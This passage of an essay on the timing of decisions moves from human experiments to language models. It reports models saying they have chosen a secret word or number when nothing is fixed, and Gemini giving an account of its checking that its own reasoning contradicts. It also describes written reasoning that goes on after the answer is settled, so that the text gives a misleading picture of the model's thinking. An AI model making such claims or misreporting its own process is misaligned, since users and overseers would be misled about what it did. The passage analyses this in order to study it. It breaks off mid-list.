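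That is more than a second earlier than the clock suggests. The readiness potential in the same experiment began even earlier, 2.17 seconds before movement. Triggiani and colleagues report the explanation that people who are prompted to check for an intention can detect it well before they would notice it unprompted. A tone might also create the awareness it is supposed to detect. *Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) compared conditions with and without tones and found that the tones made people act about 300 milliseconds sooner, though the brain's preparation for the movement looked the same. The method also needs about 300 trials per person, so it cannot show when any single decision was made.

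The awareness criterion therefore has to specify what kind of awareness it requires. Suppose the woman realises only on Wednesday morning that she settled on the first job the night before. If her friend had asked her at midnight, she might have answered at once that she was taking it. She was aware of her decision on Tuesday if being able to report it is enough, but only on Wednesday if she must have noticed it.

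### Defending a choice one never made

People can also be wrong about whether they decided at all. Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass had participants press a button as quickly as possible when a symbol appeared. On some trials the symbol then changed colour, which meant they could choose whether to press or hold back. Afterwards they said whether they had chosen or had been unable to stop in time. Some of the presses they described as chosen were as fast as presses on trials that offered no choice. Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes these as failed attempts to stop that people mistook for decisions.

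Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a more striking mistake, which they called choice blindness. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two women's faces in a pair of photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on a few trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of these swaps immediately, and no more than about a quarter even when later suspicions were counted.

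People who missed the swap explained why they had preferred the face in front of them. Some gave reasons that could not have led to their actual choice, such as liking earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none. The explanations sounded much like the ones people gave for choices they had really made.

Participants may have been fully conscious of choosing when they pointed to one of the two faces. A few seconds later, they failed to notice that the outcome did not match their choice, and they sincerely defended that outcome. Most of them had little reason to keep track, since the faces belonged to strangers they would never meet. The woman would presumably notice if someone switched her two contracts. But if a colleague misremembered why she had taken the job and asked her to elaborate, she might well do so. A confident account of a decision after the fact is therefore weak evidence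 of how the person made it, and occasionally even of which option they chose.

### A race between going and stopping

Libet thought that a person might still consciously veto an act after feeling the urge, in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement. One objection is that the veto must itself have a cause. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, found that brain activity before a signal predicted whether people would freely choose to hold back. Whatever causes a veto, there is a last moment when it can stop the act, and the stopping criterion dates the decision to that moment.

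Psychologists usually analyse stopping as a race, following a model that Gordon Logan and William Cowan published in 1984. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a light comes on, but tries not to press if a tone follows. The light starts a "go" process that ends in a press, and the tone starts a "stop" process that prevents one. Whichever finishes first determines what happens. If G is the time the go process takes, d is the delay between light and tone, and S is the time the stop process takes, she stops successfully when

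d + S < G.

Suppose G is 450 milliseconds and S is 220. If the tone comes 200 milliseconds after the light, the stop process finishes at 420, and she doesn't press the button. If the tone comes at 250, the stop process wouldn't finish until 470, so she presses the button at 450.

An experimenter can't time a successful stop directly, because nothing happens when it succeeds, but S can be worked out from the model. Suppose a person fails to stop on 40 per cent of trials when the tone comes after 200 milliseconds. If the tone doesn't slow the go process, these must be the trials on which she would have been fastest anyway. Suppose also that on trials without a tone, 40 per cent of her presses come within 420 milliseconds. The stop process must then have finished at about 420 milliseconds, so it took about 220 milliseconds.

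When people move spontaneously, no light starts the go process, so the experimenter has to detect the movement as it develops. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft, John-Dylan Haynes and others did this with a game. A participant earned points by pressing a foot pedal at any time while a light was green. A computer trained to recognise her readiness potential monitored her brain activity and turned the light red when it detected one. She lost points if she pressed after that.

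Participants could often cancel a movement after the computer had detected the build-up. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review co-written by Schultze-Kraft, puts the limit at about 200 milliseconds before the movement began, though it varied from trial to trial. If the light turned red any later, participants could no longer avoid starting to move, but they sometimes stopped before pressing the pedal all the way down. In Matsuhashi and Hallett's experiment, tones played less than about 130 milliseconds before movement came too late for participants to cancel. People react faster to sounds than to lights, which may explain part of the difference.

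These results are strong evidence against treating the start of the readiness potential as the decision. If the start of the signal marked an irrevocable decision to move, people could not have cancelled the movement half a second later.

But the estimates of 130 and 200 milliseconds show how late a signal can arrive and still work, not directly when a choice becomes fixed. On the race model, this limit falls before the movement because the person needs time to see the light or hear the tone and then stop her muscles. If this takes her 200 milliseconds, a signal 150 milliseconds before the movement comes too late, even though nothing else about the movement has become irreversible. A quicker person could respond to a later signal, but it would be strange to say that she therefore decides later, since the two people may differ only in their reflexes.

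A cancelled press also doesn't always show that a participant changed her mind. Before the game started, each participant already meant to press while the light was green and hold back if it turned red. A participant who holds back at a red light is following that plan, just as a driver who brakes at a crossing still intends to drive home.

### Whether a decision has to be irrevocable

Despite these difficulties, some decisions do seem to be made only when it is too late to stop. A diver on the high board announces three times that she will jump, and each time walks to the edge and steps back. People watching will have stopped believing her, and may reasonably say that she has not decided until her feet leave the board. With the stopping criterion, they don't have to guess what she was thinking at the edge. They also avoid mistaking a passing enthusiasm for a decision, as someone might who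 believed a friend who said every January that he was leaving his job.

People can still reverse most decisions, though, for a long time after making them. The woman can turn down the job after accepting it, or resign after her first morning. If deciding to start work required that she could no longer stop herself, she would decide at about the moment she walked through the door. Decisions would then come too late for anyone to plan around them, and on Bratman's account, making such planning possible is much of the point of deciding in advance.

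An outcome can also become impossible to stop before anyone has decided on it. Suppose the second firm's offer expires at noon on Thursday while the woman is still comparing the two jobs. After noon she can no longer take the second job, but she hasn't decided against it. A defender of the criterion could require that the agent make the action unstoppable on purpose. That would exclude the expired offer, but the criterion would then depend on the agent's purpose, which is the subject of the intention criterion.

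The phrase "can no longer stop" is also ambiguous. Once the diver is in the air, she physically can't return to the board, whereas the woman can still pull out after signing if she accepts a penalty. Few choices outside the laboratory become irrevocable in the diver's sense. Usually, the penalty for going back just grows, and one has to choose how large it must be for the decision to count as made, as with the cut-off for closure.

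The criterion is still useful to people who want to intervene, such as the woman's brother. The last moment an action can be stopped depends on who is trying to stop it. She may be unable to stop signing once the pen is moving, while he can still pull the paper away.

### Removing one's own options

In these experiments, the participants' nerves and muscles determined their point of no return. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who create one deliberately. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that they can gain a stronger position by giving up the freedom to back down.

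In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. The buyer could say that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $18,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and cannot undo it, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

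The bet works only if the seller learns of it in time. If she had signed a similar bet first, promising to forfeit money if she accepted less than $20,000, the buyer would have to give way. If both had signed without telling each other, there would be no sale, although both would have gained from one.

For Schelling, a person can bring about irrevocability by deciding. The buyer decides to make the bet but can change his mind until he signs it. He has decided before any option disappears, which counts against the view that deciding is the same thing as losing the power to stop. Someone who holds the stopping criterion might answer that he had only planned to bind himself, and decided when he signed. But that doesn't explain why he called the third party, drew up the terms and reached for the pen.

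People can use the same method on themselves. Someone who expects to switch off her alarm and go back to sleep can put the clock across the room. The woman who expects the rival firm's lunch to weaken her preference could sign the first contract on Wednesday instead of resolving to stay firm. She might not keep a resolution on Thursday afternoon, but the contract would still bind her. Kavka's billionaire had to forbid arrangements of this kind.

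A person can bind herself to an action without being settled on it, however. The woman may sign early because she is still undecided and wants to stop wavering. A person can also bind herself to do something she hopes never to do. For example, she might threaten to sue a partner if the partner breaks an agreement, and pay a lawyer in advance to file the case automatically. On the day the partner breaks it, she may badly want to let the matter drop. If she has given up the power to call the lawyer off, the case goes ahead anyway, even though she could honestly have said that morning that she had not decided to sue.

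## Language models that say they have chosen before anything is fixed

A chatbot asked to think of a number between 1 and 10 and keep it secret will usually reply that it has one. If a person said this, we would take it as a report of a choice she had just made. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can be wrong about their choices, but the participants had at least picked one of the two faces, whereas a language model may not have picked a number at all.

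Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave an early statement of the problem in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, using twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and answers every question about that object. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot instead makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is not alive, is made of metal and fits in one hand. A spoon, a coin and a key all match that description, and nothing yet makes one of them the secret object. Each new answer rules out some of the remaining objects.

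Shanahan and colleagues propose a simple check. The player gives up and asks what the object was, and the model says it was a spoon. The player then regenerates that reply. Sometimes the model will name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which it should not do if it had picked the spoon at the start. They add that developers could easily fix this, for example by giving the model a hidden monologue in which it records a specific object.

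### Ten chances that must add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure the idea in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. The user tells the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After an acknowledgement that the model has done so, the user asks about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 3?" The researchers ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

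If the model has fixed on a number before the question arrives, and answers honestly, it will say "yes" to exactly one of the ten possible questions. The chance that it says "yes" to the question about 3 is then the chance that it picked 3, and the ten chances add up to 1. This holds even if the model favors some numbers. If it always picks 7, for example, the chance is 1 for 7 and 0 for every other number.

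Now imagine a model with these results:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |

The total is 0.48, which is also the average count of numbers to which the model would say "yes" per conversation. Since the count in each conversation must be a whole number, the model would deny all ten numbers in at least 52 per cent of conversations, after claiming to be thinking of one of them.

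Huang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025.

| Sum of the ten chances | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o (May and November 2024 versions), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 0.005 to 0.045 | QwQ-32B, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B |
| 0.205 | o3-mini |
| 0.465 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 0.640 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 0.980 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 1.085 | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) |
| 1.195 | Llama 3.1 405B |

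They list the remaining model, o1-mini, at −0.005, which must be a mistake because probabilities can't be negative. They suspect the zeros arise because most guesses at a secret number are wrong, so a model that only predicts how such conversations go will favour "no". A low sum could also mean that the model had a number and lied about it, but there is no obvious reason for seven models to lie every time in a game with nothing at stake.

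The sums close to 1 are weaker evidence of a real choice than they seem. The August version of GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in about 60 per cent of conversations, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. A model that had picked a number would have a sum of about 1 on every range, but GPT-4o's sum changed when the researchers changed the range. With the numbers 1 to 3, it was 2.18, so on average the model would have said "yes" to more than two of the three. The sum was zero with only 1 and 2, and 0.08 with 1 to 20. The 1.085 is therefore probably a coincidence.

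In a second game, the model supposedly thinks of an object and answers up to 250 comparisons, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant or shorter than a pencil. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average before its answers ruled out every object on the list, and it reached the end without contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of games. This game provides weaker evidence about secret choices, because many of the contradictions must have come from poor comparisons. Even when the researchers told the model at each step which object it had, and supplied the correct rankings, it got through only 27.5 per cent of games.

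The third experiment used a magic trick. The user tells the model to think of four numbers in order, repeat them to make eight, and then move and discard numbers according to instructions. The trick guarantees that the last number left matches one set aside earlier. Most models without written reasoning rarely gave two matching numbers at the end, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did so in all 150 trials. Its earlier turns contained no numbers, only acknowledgements like "I've got 4 numbers". Presumably it chose four numbers when the final question came and then worked through every step. The user would have seen an answer consistent with the model having chosen the numbers nine turns earlier, as it had claimed.

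### Playing Hangman without a word

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and draws a blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host fills in any that are in the word. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that sees only the visible conversation can't host the game properly.

Suppose the player has reached _AT, and both "cat" and "bat" are still possible. The player guesses C. The host must fill in the C if its word is "cat" and say that there is no C if its word is "bat". The conversation so far is identical in both cases. A host that works only from the conversation will therefore respond the same way whichever word it is supposed to have, so it can't be sure of being right in both cases.

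Such an agent draws its reply from probabilities π(reply | H, x), where H is the conversation so far and x is the latest guess. The rules of the game require the reply R(s, H, x), which also depends on the secret word s. When two words fit the same H but require different replies, no single set of probabilities can guarantee the correct reply for both. An agent that tosses a coin between the two replies will be wrong half the time. The agent could write its word into the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret.

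The proof assumes that the same conversation is compatible with different secret words. It doesn't apply to an agent whose word is always "planet", because that agent could answer every guess correctly without keeping any record. It also doesn't apply to an agent that uses a fixed rule to work out its word from the player's opening message, and does this again at every turn. A language model could in principle do something similar, because the same text always produces the same activations. But an agent without private memory can't pick a word at random and then stick to it.

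Baldelli and colleagues played the opening turns of a game with a model, then split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fit the game so far and included the word the model had revealed.

Suppose the player has found the last two letters of a six-letter word, _ _ _ _ ET, and has learned that it contains no I. The model reveals "planet", and the other candidates are "market", "basket", "rocket" and "packet". The outcome depends on which candidates the model confirms:

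| Outcome | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Confirms "planet" and denies the other four |
| Over-confirmation | Confirms "planet" and also, say, "market" |
| State substitution | Denies "planet" and confirms "market" |
| All denial | Denies all five |
| Leakage | Has already given the word away in the conversation |

They ran the same test on a simulated medical exercise, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. A failure would matter more here, because a model that has not chosen a condition beforehand may judge the trainee against a diagnosis it settled on only when she asked for the answer.

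Each percentage below is the share of games, out of 50, in which the model was self-consistent. In the condition without private memory, the researchers deleted the model's reasoning after each turn.

| Model | Hangman: no private memory | Hangman: all reasoning kept | Hangman: private notes | Diagnosis: no private memory | Diagnosis: all reasoning kept | Diagnosis: private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
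| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

Without private memory, the models failed in different ways. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually denied every candidate, while the larger one often confirmed several when playing Hangman.

The private notes are a short text that the player never sees. After each turn, the software runs the model a second time to update the notes, then adds them to what the model reads on the next turn. In one game, they contained the secret word ("puzzle"), the lives remaining and the letters guessed so far. The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space needed to keep all the reasoning.

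Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from the conversation. In Hangman, none was self-consistent in more than 14 per cent of games. No secret word had been written in the conversation, so the systems had none to retrieve. On the diagnosis task, one reached 50 per cent with the larger GPT-OSS model, but most results were far lower.

Private memory isn't always enough. On the diagnosis task, Qwen3 32B scored only 18 per cent even with notes, and without them its most common failure was giving the condition away. A host has to write down a choice, consult it and keep it secret, and a model can fail at any of these. When the software let the model decide when to update its notes, consistency was mostly lower. Qwen3 32B's consistency in Hangman, for example, fell from 92 to 12 per cent.

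### A word chosen and then lost

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three claimed to have a word and answered the first guess as if they did. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary showed that it had settled on "galaxy" before telling the player it had a word. When the player asked whether there was an A, Gemini's new reasoning gave the word as "jungle", and it replied that there was no A.

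Unlike the model in the case that Shanahan and colleagues described, Gemini does seem to have picked a word. If so, its statement that it had chosen was true at the time. But the first word was gone by the next turn and had no effect on the answer, so in the terms used for the job offer, it never became the operative choice for anything after the opening move.

The researchers then asked each model to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere it could see. All three said it was not. Gemini added that it had been checking each letter against every word that would fit the board, but in its reasoning summary it had checked the guess against "jungle". A model's statement that it never chose is also a report made after the fact, and the wording of the question strongly suggested that answer.

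### Reading a later answer as an earlier choice

A model that names 7 at the end of a game may not have picked 7 at the beginning. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of assuming that it did. The paper is a September 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, but its central argument can be checked without relying on his data.

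Suppose a user runs the same guessing game a hundred times. The program uses temperature 0 until the last question, so the model produces the same text every time. When the user finally asks for the number, the program switches to random sampling, and the model answers 7 in some runs and 3 or 8 in others. Just before that question, all hundred runs contained the same text, and the same model had processed it in the same way, so no difference between them could have made 7 the secret number in one run and 3 in another. The difference arose when the program drew the answer at random.

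Even if a model always answers 7 once the randomness is removed from sampling, it may not have favoured 7 before it was asked which number it chose. The question is new text that changes the model's activations, so the answer shows only which number the model favours after reading it.

Shkolnikov applies this to a study by Luo, Xu and colleagues, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026). They told one model to secretly pick from ten numbers, or ten named things, while another asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the model had picked. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns in the number game and 23 per cent in the game with named things. It changed at least once in every game, although a second model that checked GPT-4o's replies to the player found no contradictions. Luo, Xu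 and colleagues concluded that the model's hidden goal drifts during the game. Shkolnikov offers the simpler explanation that the model may never have picked anything, in which case there was no goal to drift and each new turn only changed which item it would name if asked.

He tested this with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten, and they changed from turn to turn much as Luo, Xu and colleagues had found. In a second version, a hidden instruction told the model that its secret choice was option 8. When asked, the model then gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and its answers hardly drifted. In a third version, the program drew a choice at random from the model's probabilities and put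 it into the text. The model's later answers matched that choice about 99 per cent of the time.

These results also suggest that random sampling errors are too rare to explain frequent changes in the regeneration check. When a choice was in the text, both models almost always reported it correctly. A chatbot that had really picked a spoon should therefore rarely say "coin" on the second try because of random sampling.

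In Shkolnikov's main condition, the test software wrote "DONE" and the answers to the yes-or-no questions that followed. This made the conversations identical, as the argument requires. It also prevented the models from choosing a number in private reasoning before replying, as Gemini apparently did, so the experiment doesn't rule out secret choices when models write their own replies. Both models could keep a choice once it was in their text, and they still named an option when asked even if their text contained no choice.

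He found the same pattern when he asked for reasons. Once a choice was in the text, the model explained it, whether or not it had an earlier reason for it. If the text also gave a reason, the model repeated that reason. So a sensible explanation for choosing 7 is no better evidence than the answer "7" itself that the model had chosen 7 at the start of the game.

### Whether a strong leaning is already a choice

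Someone could accept all this and still say that the model had chosen. Suppose a model would name 7 in 95 out of 100 reveals, so that it has a strong disposition to say 7 before anyone asks. Being settled on a job also turned out to be a disposition, so it may seem unfair to demand more from the model than from the woman with two offers.

Models do have such leanings. When Baldelli and colleagues collected the secrets their models revealed, the larger GPT-OSS model named "planet" most often, and the smaller one tended to name "python". In the diagnosis exercise, two models often named sarcoidosis, a fairly rare inflammatory disease. In the number game, the August version of GPT-4o confirmed 7 in almost 90 per cent of conversations at a temperature of 0.1.

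But a choice should also govern what the agent does before the reveal. A host who has picked "planet" will fill in the P when the player guesses it and will deny that the word is "market". Of the four models, the larger GPT-OSS model had the strongest leaning towards a single word, yet without private memory it was self-consistent in only 12 per cent of Hangman games. It would often name "planet" when asked for the word and then confirm other words too, so the leaning didn't guide all its answers as a choice would. Mele's Ed, who expected to retaliate but was still undecided, is a human example of a leaning without a choice.

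The reply is more persuasive when the model leans completely toward one word. A model might name "planet" however the player words the question, deny every other word and give the right answer for every letter. The player couldn't distinguish it from a host that had picked "planet" and remembered it. On the evidence criterion, the matter was settled before the game began, just as it was for the woman if nothing could have turned her against the first job. On the intention criterion, the model may still not have made a decision, since it was never unsettled about which word to use. It would have an operative choice without ever having made one, and its statement that it had "just thought of a word" would be right that there was a word but wrong about the timing.

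### Products that keep their hidden reasoning

The impossibility proof applies only to agents that see nothing beyond the public conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic told developers in its documentation that they could usually leave out the reasoning from earlier turns or let Anthropic's software remove it. The main exception was tool use. Once the earlier reasoning was removed, a word that Claude had chosen while working on its first reply would be unavailable when it wrote its second.

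Anthropic has since changed this. According to its support article *Preserved thinking*, developers receive the model's reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message, so that Claude has the full context. On its recent models, Anthropic turns reasoning on by default and hides the text unless the developer asks for a summary. So if Claude picks "galaxy" in its reasoning on the first turn, the word can still be available on the second, although the player never sees it. This is close to the condition in which Baldelli and colleagues kept all the reasoning, where their four models were self-consistent in 82 to 98 per cent of Hangman games.

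A choice kept in this way can still disappear. Anthropic's technical documentation describes several ways a conversation can lose its earlier reasoning. The developer may edit an earlier message and have the affected reasoning removed, or switch to a model that can't read it. In a long conversation, the developer may replace earlier turns with a summary, and the secret word then survives only if the summary includes it. The model also decides how much to reason about each request, so it may reply "I've got one!" without reasoning first, in which case there is no word to preserve.

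Other companies' products may work differently from Anthropic's. The player usually can't tell from the conversation whether the model has stored a word, has lost one or never had one, because the statement "I've thought of a word" looks the same in all three cases.

When Baldelli and colleagues challenged Gemini, it generated a possible remedy in which the host could publish a hash of the word at the start of the game. A hash is a code that a program computes from the word and that is very hard to turn back into the word. When the host reveals the word at the end, the player computes its hash and checks that the two match. The host then can't change the word without the player finding out, which makes the opening declaration much more like Schelling's enforceable bet. The host would still need private memory, because it couldn't recover the word from the hash. A model without a tool for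 computing hashes might also write a string that only looks like a hash, and the player wouldn't discover this until the end of the game.

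## When a language model's answer stops changing as it reasons

In the guessing games, models announced a choice before anything was fixed. When a model reasons in writing, it may instead keep weighing the options for several hundred words after its answer has stopped changing. Researchers interrupt the model to look for the point where its answer stops changing. This method applies the evidence criterion, with the model's own reasoning as the evidence instead of clicks or moving dots. Models are also easier to test this way than rats or people, because an experimenter can return to the same point in the text repeatedly.

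### Cutting the reasoning short

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), where Lanham, Chen and colleagues called it "early answering". They gave a model with 175 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from eight tests and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. Most chains were three to six sentences long. They then asked the model to answer with none of the chain, with its first sentence, with its first two sentences, and so on. If the answer after a given sentence matches the answer after the full chain, the later sentences did not change it.

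The chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. On the algebra problems, the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two sentences of its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues found little connection between how often reasoning changes a model's answers and how much it improves them. On questions from a Chinese civil service exam in logic, reasoning changed answers more often than on any other test except algebra, yet it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. It must have changed answers from right to wrong nearly as often as from wrong to right.

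Models now write much longer chains of reasoning, often thousands of tokens, and separate them from the answer with a special marker. In recent versions of the method, researchers insert that marker early and add the opening words of an answer, so the model only has to fill in a letter or a number. Developers use similar interruptions to save computing time. *GLOBE* (2026), a paper on when to end a model's reasoning, examines systems that request a trial answer whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", and stop the reasoning if the model is confident. It finds that these trial answers work best early in the chain and become less useful later.

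### Finding the last change

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, force an answer after every sentence and look for the last time it changes. Suppose a model writes six sentences about a question with four options:

| Sentences of reasoning so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | D | D | D |
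| Answer after smoothing | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

If A(i) is the forced answer after sentence i, the last switch follows step

t* = the largest i for which A(i) ≠ A(i+1).

Here t* is 3, because the answer is C after three sentences and D from the fourth onwards.

The single B is probably not a real change of mind. Datta and colleagues found about three such brief reversals per chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They filter out these reversals by accepting a new answer only once it has held for a set number of steps. The bottom row of the table shows the result when that number is two. The B disappears, but the model has to give D twice before it is accepted, so the last switch now comes after step 4 instead of step 3.

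The rule detects the switch late because it uses only the answers so far. A researcher with the complete chain could discard the B and still correctly identify when the model switched to D. A program that has to decide whether to stop the model now can't see the later answers, so it risks stopping too soon unless it waits. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that systems that stop at the first confident answer often stop while the model's recent answers are still fluctuating.

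### Four kinds of task

For Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries. After the last switch, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The four kinds of task differed a great deal. These are the results after smoothing:

| Task | Queries in which the answer changed | Tokens after the last switch | Share of all reasoning tokens |
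|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33% | 867 | 43% |
| Numerical answer | 77% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 856 | 57% |

The token averages seem to cover only the queries in which the answer changed. If they included the others, the last row would show nearly 100 per cent, because when the answer never changes, all of the reasoning comes after it is stable. The figure of 856 tokens for choosing a tool therefore probably comes from about a dozen queries out of a thousand. It also follows that the figure of 760 tokens understates how much reasoning comes after the answer is stable, since it leaves out the queries in which the model gave the same answer before it had reasoned at all.

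The result for tools is the most relevant to what a model does rather than what it says. The model had to pick one tool from a list, and it nearly always picked the one it would have picked without reasoning. The larger Qwen3 models behaved the same way. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was less consistent. In its high-effort setting, its choice changed at some point in 13 per cent of queries, or 4 per cent after smoothing. The task was simple, however. None of the tools needed further details, such as a message's recipient, and many of the choices may have been obvious.

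A stable answer can be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, the smoothed answer never changed in almost half of the queries, yet only 5 per cent of all final answers were correct. Reasoning can still be necessary even if the answers to many questions stabilise early. When Datta and colleagues removed it altogether, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numerical ones.

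### The largest jump in confidence

A forced answer records only which option comes first. A model's favourite can stay the same while its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.95, and counting switches would miss this. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore track confidence. They force an answer after each sentence and record the probability of the answer's first token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this probability most:

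i* = the i for which p(i) − p(i−1) is largest.

If confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning and 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.65.

Every chain has a largest rise, even if confidence climbs almost evenly, so the definition doesn't guarantee that anything sudden happened. The size of the rise is the evidence for a sudden change. When GPT-OSS 20B worked on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues also report that after the boundary, confidence always stayed above the midpoint between its levels with no reasoning and with the full reasoning.

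Measuring confidence from an answer's first token can mislead when two answers begin with the same token. If the final answer is 49 but the model at first favours 420, both may start with the token "4", and the model will seem confident of 49 before it is. Scalena and colleagues discarded the chains where this happened, which were about 9 per cent of the total but more than half of those that Google's Gemma 4 26B wrote for one set of competition problems.

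Across four tests of mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 usually reached the boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 per cent. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the model than on how hard the task is. But in *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that difficulty matters a good deal in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recalling facts, they could detect the final answer long before the text revealed it, but on difficult science questions they found what they call genuine reasoning.

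Part of this disagreement may come from which questions each team kept. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, along with reasoning chains that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These filters removed most of the easy questions, where the effect of difficulty would have been clearest.

For the same reason, one cannot simply combine Scalena and colleagues' figures with those of Datta and colleagues, who kept the questions on which the answer never changed. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right immediately and never changes its answer, while on the other 40 the answer settles halfway through. Datta and colleagues would report that the answer changed in 40 per cent of queries. Scalena and colleagues would discard the 60 and report that the model commits at the halfway point. Both reports would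 be correct, but if all the chains were equally long, 80 per cent of the reasoning across all 100 questions would come after the answer was stable, not the 50 per cent a reader of the second report might assume.

### Changing the numbers before and after the boundary

If the boundary marks a real change, altering the reasoning before it should affect the answer more than altering the reasoning after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS 20B on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They shifted randomly chosen numbers in the reasoning up or down by as much as 5, then made the model answer again. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

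| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but some of it probably arises because the two conditions are not quite comparable. When the damage came after the boundary, the model could still read all of the sound reasoning before the boundary, whereas earlier damage left no later text in which the model might have caught the error.

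Altering half the numbers in the text after the boundary changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, so Scalena and colleagues go too far when they say that this text has little or no influence on the answer. The model may have copied a wrong number from a sentence near the end that restated its result, but even then it was using the later text.

The wording of the reasoning does little to show where the answer stops changing. Sentences that open with "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after that point as before it. The answer is often already settled when the model writes "Wait, let me check that again", even though a reader would naturally think the question was still open.

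Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal state showed a large shift in belief, so they take these expressions to reflect genuine uncertainty. The two findings are compatible because they compared whole responses, while Scalena and colleagues compared parts of a response, after a selection that had removed most of the responses without a large shift. The word "wait" may therefore be good evidence that the model changed its answer at some point in the chain but poor evidence that it is about to do so.

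### Yes against no, token by token

Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of commitment avoids the question of whether models have intentions, measure more finely, after every token. They gave Qwen3-4B simple questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a template of five lines, which worked out the sum step by step and ended with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each position before the verdict, the researchers calculated how probable the model would find each final line if it came next. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the log-odds of yes against no:

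δ(t) = log P(yes at t) − log P(no at t)

A positive δ favours yes and a negative one favours no. At δ = 2, yes has about 88 per cent of the probability that the two answers share. The commitment time is the earliest position t, before the answer is readable, that meets three conditions:

- the favoured answer at t is the one the model eventually gives,
- δ(t) is at least 2 or at most −2,
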